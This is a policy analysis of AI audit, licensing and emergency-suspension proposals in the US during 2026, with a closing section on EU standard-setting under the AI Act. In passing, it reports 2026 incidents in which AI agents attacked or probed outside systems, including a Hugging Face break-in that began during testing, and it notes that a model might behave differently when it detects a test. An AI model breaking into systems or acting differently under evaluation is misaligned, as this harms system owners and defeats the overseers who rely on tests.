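By December 2026, OpenAI, a large coalition of safety and consumer groups, and members of both parties in Congress had endorsed mandatory outside audits of the largest AI developers. Illinois had enacted an audit requirement, Congress was still debating its own, and most testing remained voluntary. Support seems to be broad more because audits can force developers to do so little than because of the technical language around them, though the evidence comes from a handful of bills and one leaked draft.

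### What each kind of test costs a developer

Under the mildest arrangement, developers choose whether to let outsiders test their models. President Trump set up such a process by executive order in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes it as a voluntary framework in which some developers share models with the government before release so that officials can assess risks to national security and cybersecurity. Taking part requires some staff time, and developers can decline to share any model.

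A law can instead require developers to assess their own models. Developers can then no longer choose to skip an assessment when a rival is about to release something, and they need lawyers to check what they publish. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are roughly at this stage, since they require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan.

Outside audits come in two forms. In a compliance audit, an outsider reads the developer's internal records to check whether it kept its promises, so a developer with a weak plan can pass by following it. In an adequacy assessment, the outsider judges whether the plan is good enough. Both expose trade secrets to outsiders, but only an adequacy assessment can lead to a finding that the developer's safety work is too weak.

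The auditors' fee is probably the smallest part of what an evaluation rule costs a developer, which should worry more about what officials can do with the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer needs 20 auditors at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. A company that spends $3.3 billion a year on AI development would barely notice. But suppose its new model earns $300 million a month and the government suspends it for 45 days because of what the auditors found. The company would lose about $450 million in sales. Even a one-in-20 chance of suspension has an expected cost of $22.5 million, more than twice the auditors' fee.

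### Two institutes with new names

Government testing began with the AI Safety Institutes that Britain and the United States each announced in November 2023. Neither could compel developers to take part, but developers let them examine models under voluntary agreements. In February 2025, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. In June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

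The British change was mostly in emphasis. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. But dangerous capabilities had been the institute's main subject from the start. Its technical staff grew from about 30 in the spring of 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, on a budget of roughly £66 million a year, which suggests that it did not retreat from testing. Much of that growth was under way before the renaming, so it can't be attributed to the new name.

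The American mandate changed more. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign rules. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. It also continued to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

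Funding and staffing provide less evidence about the effects of the American renaming. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, and CAISI was still a small office in 2025. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, four months before the renaming, so the change of president is a more likely reason for her departure.

The American institute's new name is a technical framing, because it replaces "safety", a word the Trump administration associated with its opponents, with "standards". That may have helped the institute survive. However, the Biden administration had presented both the institute and the duty to report large training runs as technical measures. The Trump administration kept the institute but abolished the duty, which was the only one of the two that had required developers to do anything.

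### Audit rules in the states

California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, but Illinois legislators kept theirs in SB 315, which they passed in 2026. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Future of Privacy Forum notes that penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations, and that the bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in June. By October, Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* was listing Illinois among the states that had enacted safeguards for frontier AI. SB 315 doesn't set up a system for licensing auditors, so the effect of the audit requirement depends heavily on how strictly the state interprets "independent".

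Two Californian bills from 2025 tried instead to organise a supply of trustworthy auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers of certified models would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way for people to report misconduct. It would not have required developers to hire an auditor.

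Developers had little reason to fight either idea, and SB 813 offered them something valuable. In September 2026, OpenAI backed Californian legislation to accredit independent organisations that governments could use to examine AI developers, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. Diario Libre doesn't name the bill, but its description is closer to SB 813 than to AB 1405.

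In Virginia, an early version of SB 384 would have licensed verifiers. The version that became law only calls for a legislative commission to study the idea.

### How the federal scheme would work

The most developed audit proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, each developer would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", a private body that would check compliance and judge whether the company's precautions were adequate.

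The verifiers would see unredacted documents, subject to reasonable security limits. Their reports would have to list the material they reviewed, the methods they used and any serious weaknesses they found. The draft would write CAISI into law. Mondaq emphasises the center's role in developing voluntary guidelines, but the draft would also let the center's director order an extra audit after a safety incident or a major change to a model.

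Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Safety groups objected mainly to a clause that would override state laws on AI development. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, for example, welcomed the bill's focus on catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states.

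The draft also had a procedural problem. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees because it covered subjects from teacher training to research funding. The sponsors divided it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The sponsors put the audit scheme in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July and which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

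The new bill applied the most demanding duty to fewer companies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers, each including the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan, undergo a yearly compliance audit |
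| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in 36 months | Keep a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, not CAISI's director, would license the verifiers. If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. A developer that broke the audit rules would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that only just qualified as very large would be spending about $9 million a day on AI development, so the fine for one continuing violation could equal about a ninth of that spending.

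The verifiers' central task is also much less technical than it sounds, because Congress would be letting licensed experts decide how much danger the public should accept. They would have to judge whether precautions are good enough that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". If a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a $500 billion disaster, a verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 1% would expect a loss of $5 billion and pass the model. Another who puts it at 5% would expect a loss of $25 billion and fail it. No instrument can measure which of them is right, and they might also disagree about whether the developer's profits count as benefits.

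### Is it the framing or the mildness?

Several supporters of audits spoke up within four days in September 2026. On the 14th, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that the company could support the bill's verification requirement, according to Diario Libre. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had never before backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, and that it supported only parts of the bill. On the 16th, a coalition letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent. On the 17th, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said auditing was one subject on which large developers and safety advocates already agreed.

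Technical framing is a plausible explanation. People can favour an audit without sounding hostile to business, and mandatory testing also polls well with voters of both parties. Verification has a further attraction for Republicans because it puts much of the AI expertise in private organisations. In the state survey, Republicans were much less keen than Democrats on building up the government's own expertise. Future of Privacy Forum describes verification as a middle ground between companies assessing themselves and the government reviewing models directly.

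*Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office, uses both reassuring and alarming language. Trahan calls the bill "commonsense" and Obernolte promises "clear rules of the road", but Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, calls the situation "a four-alarm fire". The calm language may have held the coalition together, but his alarm doesn't seem to have driven away the three Republican sponsors.

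Outside supporters described the bill in almost opposite ways. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. It also quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a free-market think tank, who praised it as "light-touch". Both can be right, since a bill can go further than its predecessors and still leave most of the industry alone. But Hammond's support depended on the bill's restraint, and he might not have supported a stronger bill that used the same vocabulary.

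OpenAI had an extra reason to agree because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just promised to admit outside evaluators voluntarily, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar commitment. Once a company has decided to pay for evaluators, a law requiring them costs it less and makes its competitors pay too. Several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents attacked or probed outside systems had also drawn attention to testing and made outright opposition harder to defend.

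A leaked bill from Anthropic comes closer to testing the two explanations. In October, Politico published a draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft kept the FRONTIER Act's language of independent assessment and much of its structure, but changed what officials could do with the findings.

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of verifiers | Licensed by Commerce | Registered with Commerce |
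| Report of imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Who can suspend a model | The commerce secretary, subject to court review | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Power to write detailed rules | Substantial | Almost none |

The last row follows Bullock's comparison, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Trahan's office, perhaps with Republican votes in mind, calls the same rule-making power in its own bill "narrow". Bullock also thought Anthropic's draft gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did. Anthropic had therefore made the evaluation somewhat stronger while weakening its consequences, as one would expect of a developer from the invented figures above.

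Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Both bills used much the same technical language, and the reaction depended on the enforcement powers.

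This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that organised groups care more about how mild a rule is than how it is framed. The draft would also have overridden state audit laws, which was enough on its own to anger safety groups. Anthropic may also have had reasons other than profit to want a judge involved. Bullock suggests that even someone who takes safety seriously might hesitate to give strong emergency powers to a president who could use them against a company he disliked.

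### An accord with no penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, and Trump said he would appoint someone to supervise the arrangement.

The accord and the FRONTIER Act both involve outside auditors, but the accord has no legal force. A company that dismissed its auditor could face daily fines under the Act but would only be breaking a promise under the accord. Two weeks earlier, ARI's letter had warned that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow.

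The accord counts against the view that technical framing won over the industry. Its title refers to superintelligence, the president launched it in person, and it was widely publicised. Yet Meta, which had fought SB 1047, signed it, as did Nvidia, which had spent heavily to oppose chip controls. The obvious explanation is that it required little of them. Companies also had reason to please the president, and some may have hoped that a voluntary accord would make legislation seem less urgent.

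### The FRONTIER Act in December

When the FRONTIER Act was two months old, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, which improved Trahan's bargaining position. On 19 November, she published an outline of a stronger version, which would let more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a week later, no bill text had followed.

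According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected as their caucus chair for the new Congress, was drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

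The bipartisan sponsorship was weakening even though both sponsors still wanted audits. Rising attention may have contributed by making Democrats more confident that voters wanted strict rules. But Trahan had also changed the bill, so Obernolte faced a new political situation and had new provisions to object to. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for frontier safety legislation but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

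Audits already have some committed defenders, even though the law does not yet exist. Fathom, a non-profit that developed the verification model, promotes it to policymakers, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute also supports the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passes the bill, licensed verifiers will have a financial reason to defend audits too. Patashnik's work on lasting reforms suggests that this incentive would protect the rule better than any choice of words, although verifiers might work harder to keep their contracts than to keep standards strict.

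### Who chooses the auditor?

The quality of an audit depends on the test and the person who applies it, and developers could influence both. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that evaluations can steer governments away from binding law and towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A company first says the science of testing is too young for detailed legislation. Because the company does much of that science, it becomes the authority on when the science is ready, and until then its own voluntary tests look like the responsible alternative.

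One of Yew and Judge's examples is Anthropic's response to SB 1047, in which the company called the immaturity of AI evaluation "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge don't claim that evaluations are useless or that companies promote them in bad faith. Anthropic may have been right, since a poor test written into law in 2024 could have been hard to change. But Yew and Judge's argument fits what a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, that companies prefer to fight over technical details.

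The industry raises a similar problem. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. He suggested using established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His question is fair, but it also gives companies a reason to postpone audits until it is settled. If developers supply most of the experts who settle it, they will have helped set the standards for their own audits.

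ARI's coalition wants the government to set the standards instead. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by having the under secretary write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans within 180 days, but it leaves verifiers to develop their own methods. Fathom (2026) defends this, arguing that a testing method written into statute would soon be out of date, and that competing verifiers will improve their methods if the government can revoke a licence when their work fails.

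Competition among auditors could also push standards down. At the same panel, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, said that his state's legislators were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. Anthropic's draft offered one safeguard by forbidding any link between an auditor's pay and its findings. But an auditor with three clients, each paying $10 million a year under contracts that comply with this rule, would still lose a third of its income if a harsh report led one client to switch to a gentler competitor.

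The FRONTIER Act would also ban material misrepresentations in verifiers' reports and have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. An annual review might well expose a pattern of lenient reports, though probably after some of the models were on sale. The bill has each very large developer hire its own verifier. A more direct remedy would be for Commerce to assign the verifiers and collect their fees from developers.

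Other provisions make lenient verifiers harder to catch or punish. PolicyRisk (2026), a bill-tracking site, reports that licensed verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, except for wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury. Their assessment reports to the under secretary would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. There are reasonable arguments for both provisions, since few organisations would agree to judge catastrophic risks if one honest mistake could bankrupt them, and a detailed report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But a journalist who suspected that a verifier was too close to its client could not obtain the assessment through such a request.

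## How have licensing proposals fared?

By December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring companies to get a licence before training or releasing an AI model. OpenAI and Microsoft both asked for such a law in 2023, and a Democratic and a Republican senator drafted a plan for one together. The largest developers then lost interest or turned against the idea. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, and within weeks his administration was influencing who could use the newest models.

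### What a licence adds to a test

A simple testing rule lets a company release its model once it has done the tests, while a licensing rule forbids release until an official approves it. The difference matters most when the agency doesn't act. Suppose ten companies each submit a model in a year when the agency can review only four. Under a licensing rule, six companies have to wait. If the rule only requires them to submit test results, all ten can release on schedule, and the agency reads six sets of results late.

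Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose tests suggest that a model might help someone attack a power grid, but experts disagree about how much. An official who must be satisfied that the model is safe will probably refuse permission. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on outside audits, would instead let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The secretary could easily lose if experts still disagreed.

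Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Seattle, released the most detailed current licensing scheme, the National AI Charter Act, on 1 October 2026. It is a framework that she has not yet turned into a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes its main steps.

1. An AI company applies for a charter. A company worth $1 billion or more needs approval from Congress, and a smaller one needs approval from a new National AI Charter Authority.
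2. Before releasing a high-risk system, the company must show that it is safe in an isolated government testing facility.
3. Federal officials decide whether to approve the release.
4. Executives certify every three months, under penalty of perjury, that the company is complying. Federal inspectors can order an emergency shutdown.
5. The company needs a new approval for its charter every 10 years.

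A company would therefore need one permission to operate and another for each high-risk system. When an American agency refuses a licence, the applicant can usually ask a court to check that the agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons, though judges tend to defer to the agency on technical questions. But if Congress never voted on a large company's charter, the company might have no decision to appeal.

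### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. He added that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source developers. Later that month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published a plan to license highly capable models and the data centres that run them.

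In September, senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a framework for an independent licensing body. It would have covered sophisticated general-purpose models like GPT-4 and AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. The body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have had to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

Mehlman and Perault (2024) point out in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* that companies usually resist proposals for new federal agencies, so the support from OpenAI and Microsoft was unusual. It also made others suspicious. Andreessen Horowitz told a British parliamentary inquiry that large AI companies must not be allowed to set up a "government-protected cartel". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power and rarely agreed with Marc Andreessen on technology, warned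 the same inquiry that dominant firms could use their economic power to influence regulation. Both were discussing AI rules in general, but their warning fits licensing better than any other kind of rule.

Open-source developers had a similar fear. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few companies able to get a licence. Developers would also struggle to publish a model's weights under a licence, because they can't promise an agency that every copy will stay within the licence's terms.

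Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, liked the idea of an AI agency but doubted that it should give large developers "golden ticket" licences. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, preferred to give existing agencies more resources. Mehlman and Perault conclude that AI was dividing people by their trust in new rules to protect the public, and that the usual left-right split did not explain the new alliances.

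### How the companies' positions changed

OpenAI's support for licensing did not last. In 2024, it opposed California's SB 1047, which required no licence. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership.

OpenAI's later plan for federal rules, *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, describes testing before release through the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a foundation to build on. A critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) lists the blueprint's main requirements as tests for severe risks, transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which presumably means conditions a model must meet before the government buys it. A company whose model failed to meet those conditions would lose government contracts but could still sell to everyone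 else.

The AI Now Institute thinks companies' support for regulation disappeared once political power moved towards deregulation. It may also have been easy for OpenAI to support a licence in 2023, because Congress had no detailed bill from which the company could work out what a licence would cost.

The reversal is some evidence against the cartel theory. If large developers had mainly wanted a licence to keep out competitors, we would expect them to have kept asking for one. But they could have wanted that protection in 2023 and later concluded that it was not worth the delays, or that a hostile administration might refuse them a licence.

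Hawley and Blumenthal also moved from licensing towards testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would set up a testing programme to give Congress "data-driven options" for managing risks. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says that the Energy Department would run the programme, which would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legisletter's *S. 2938* says that taking part would be compulsory, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill leaves licensing for later. According to the text introduced in the U.S. Senate, the department's plan for permanent oversight would have to recommend licensing requirements informed by the test results.

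This is a fairly pure example of technical framing, and it could make a later licence seem based on evidence instead of ideology, but Congress has not yet passed the bill.

### Is the size of government the obstacle?

Licensing should be the hardest kind of AI rule to present as technical, because it lets officials refuse permission, which expands government in a way that a reporting requirement doesn't.

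The record supports this only in part. Hawley, a Republican, co-wrote the 2023 framework, and many critics of licensing worried about corporate rather than government power. Leaving licensing out of a proposal also doesn't necessarily protect it from opposition. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes an order that President Trump planned to sign on 21 May 2026. The order would have invited companies to share models with the government up to 90 days before release, with no penalties, licensing or preclearance. Silicon Valley objected anyway, and the White House called off the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start.

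Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* reports that this version cut the voluntary review to 30 days and that the Business Software Alliance, a trade body, welcomed it. The order opens by condemning "overly burdensome regulation" (White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). The Washington Times (2026) notes that the order prohibits interpreting it as a licensing or clearance requirement.

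Yet the administration soon began to control access to new models. On 12 June, Anthropic cut off access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of export controls, and restored it on 1 July (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had ordered the company to disable access for all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited its own new model to a small group of partners at the White House's request, but said it didn't want the arrangement to be long-term.

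The administration later wrote a fuller review process and classified it. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the process remains voluntary, takes 30 days and exempts open-source models. The title of an October article by Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result well. A company could formally refuse to take part, but Anthropic's experience showed what the Commerce Department could do to a model it was worried about.

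Secrecy did not prevent opposition. The National reports that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government about the restrictions on Anthropic. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, asked what criteria officials were using and argued that the First Amendment protects people who develop and use AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also seemed to disagree with the policy.

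Large companies were more cautious. According to a Politico report relayed by Mail.ru's *Politico рассказало о тоске по Байдену в техногигантах США*, they were afraid to press the White House for clarity in case it responded with export controls. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained in the same report that officials were approving models more or less by intuition. Quiet politics usually favours business because officials depend on its expertise, but here officials could also punish a company that complained.

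An administration that disliked regulation therefore accepted a large role for government when it saw a threat to national security. That doesn't show that Congress would vote for a licence on the same grounds, because the president needed nobody's vote. The next president could also end the arrangement as easily as Trump began it.

### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

Supporters of licensing often point to industries that already need permission to operate. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's framework by comparing AI companies with banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear operators, which the law has long required to accept public conditions before they operate. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a scale of AI hazards modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with stricter safeguards at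 each level. The main political value of these comparisons is probably that they make licensing sound ordinary.

Comparisons with drug and aircraft licensing work less well as a guide to how an AI agency would make decisions. A drug company usually tests a fixed product against a particular disease, and the regulator can compare patients who took the drug with those who did not. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may change it every few weeks. Aircraft engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and measure how much stronger it is than it needs to be, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a model that might behave differently when it detects a test.

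The Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticises OpenAI's blueprint because its most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. This problem is worse for licensing than for testing, because a company can publish an unreliable test result with a warning, but an official must use it to grant or refuse a licence.

The history of these industries also gives little support to quiet rule-making. In 1937, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress began to require evidence of safety before new drugs went on sale. A demanding approval process does not guarantee an independent decision either. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

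In one respect, the case for advance approval is stronger for AI than for drugs or aircraft. An agency can ground an aircraft or recall a drug, but it can't recall a model's weights once people have copied them. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* adds that liability insurance and compensation funds assume a company can pay for the harm afterwards, which it can't do after a large enough catastrophe. This is a good reason to check the most dangerous models before release, but it doesn't help officials identify those models.

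### Would a licence protect the largest companies?

A hypothetical example shows why opponents think licensing favours large developers. Suppose a licence application costs $10 million and takes six months. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.05% of a year's sales. A start-up with $30 million in the bank that spends $3 million a month would use up $28 million before it could sell anything, so it would probably sell itself to the large developer instead.

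Wheeler goes further, arguing that a licensing agency would give big companies a place to use their political influence even if it charged no fee. The companies could recommend tests that suit their own models, and their staff would know the officials who judge the applications.

The usual response to concerns about start-ups is to exempt small companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a threshold of this kind in Anthropic's June framework, which would regulate developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. If a licensing law used the same threshold, a start-up below it would be exempt. But its investors may hope that it will grow as big as OpenAI, and it would then need a licence. That may be one reason why exemptions don't satisfy venture capital firms.

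The Trump administration's process reportedly exempts open-source models. Such an exemption protects many small developers and researchers, but it also leaves out models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

Supporters can also try to make the agency independent. Blumenthal and Hawley's conflict-of-interest rules would have helped. Charter fees would fund Jayapal's authority, which would free it from Congress's annual budget fights but make its income depend on the companies it regulates. Her framework gives small companies no general exemption, but it would bar the largest ones from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them.

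High thresholds are the most convincing of these replies, because they remove the burden on small firms regardless of who the officials are. But they don't prevent favouritism among the companies still covered, and politicians can be as partial as regulators. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A business left off the list would be at a disadvantage even if it had never wanted to build a model.

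### What Congress was considering in December 2026

Most current federal proposals would let companies release models without permission but give the government a way to stop them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Approval before release | Power to halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Charter Act (framework) | Jayapal | Yes, for high-risk systems | Federal inspectors |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | No new releases until safety rules exist | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
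| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Obernolte, Trahan | No | Commerce secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | No | Homeland Security Department |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | None announced | Emergency authority |
| Senate draft | Thune, Klobuchar, Cruz | Unclear | Government could block unsafe models |

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill is the strictest. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* says the bill would stop companies from training or releasing models above 10^25 operations until a new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. It would also ban AI that surpasses people in most fields, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some reckless violations.

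The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger rules. Maloy says companies should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. That resembles a licence, but the announcement mentions an outside check and no official approval. The sponsors were still writing the bill, so this could change.

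Powers to halt a model can have large gaps. According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt almost every new model in its first year on sale. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

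CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Six weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went further. It would let the government block models that independent tests found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

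Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to build its successors (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)). Like a licensing requirement, this would prohibit the use by default, but the prohibition would expire automatically. A company would not need an official's approval, so a short-staffed agency could not delay it for a year.

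Republicans have backed several of the powers to halt a model, including one for the Department of Homeland Security. Ordering a company to switch off its main product is a considerable use of government power, so dislike of big government can't fully explain why licensing has done worse than these powers. Republicans may accept an emergency power because it doesn't affect most releases. Jayapal's framework is a poor test of their views on licensing itself, because it also gives unions seats on company boards and keeps AI companies out of retail and banking.

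Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate from January, according to Lau and colleagues. That is four votes short of the 60 that most bills need, so a licensing law would require Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

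## What happens when the details are left to technical bodies in the EU?

The European Union had already given technical bodies much of the job of judging AI models while Congress was still debating who should do it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets broad duties and leaves engineers and appointed experts to work out what companies must do to meet them. The engineers fell behind schedule, and in July 2026 the EU gave their delays as a reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

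### Who writes which part of the Act

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and leaves most software alone. Its most detailed requirements cover high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help decide who gets credit. Developers of these systems must manage risks, use representative data and allow for human oversight, but the Act rarely specifies how much is enough. For example, it requires any remaining risk to be "acceptable".

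Legislators left much of that judgement to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it.
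3. Anyone can comment on the draft, and the national standards bodies normally vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the duties it covers.

A company can ignore the standard and prove its compliance some other way, but few will want to take that risk.

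Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of male applicants for interview and 20% of equally qualified female applicants. One standard could require the developer to measure that gap, record it and explain what it did in response. A second could fail any tool that recommends one group less than 80% as often as another. The tool can pass the first standard but fails the second, because 20 is 67% of 30. Both standards would look like engineering documents, and the Act's wording would be the same under either. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that standards bodies tend to specify a process, as the first standard does, rather than an outcome. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the group that this makes outcomes harder to enforce.

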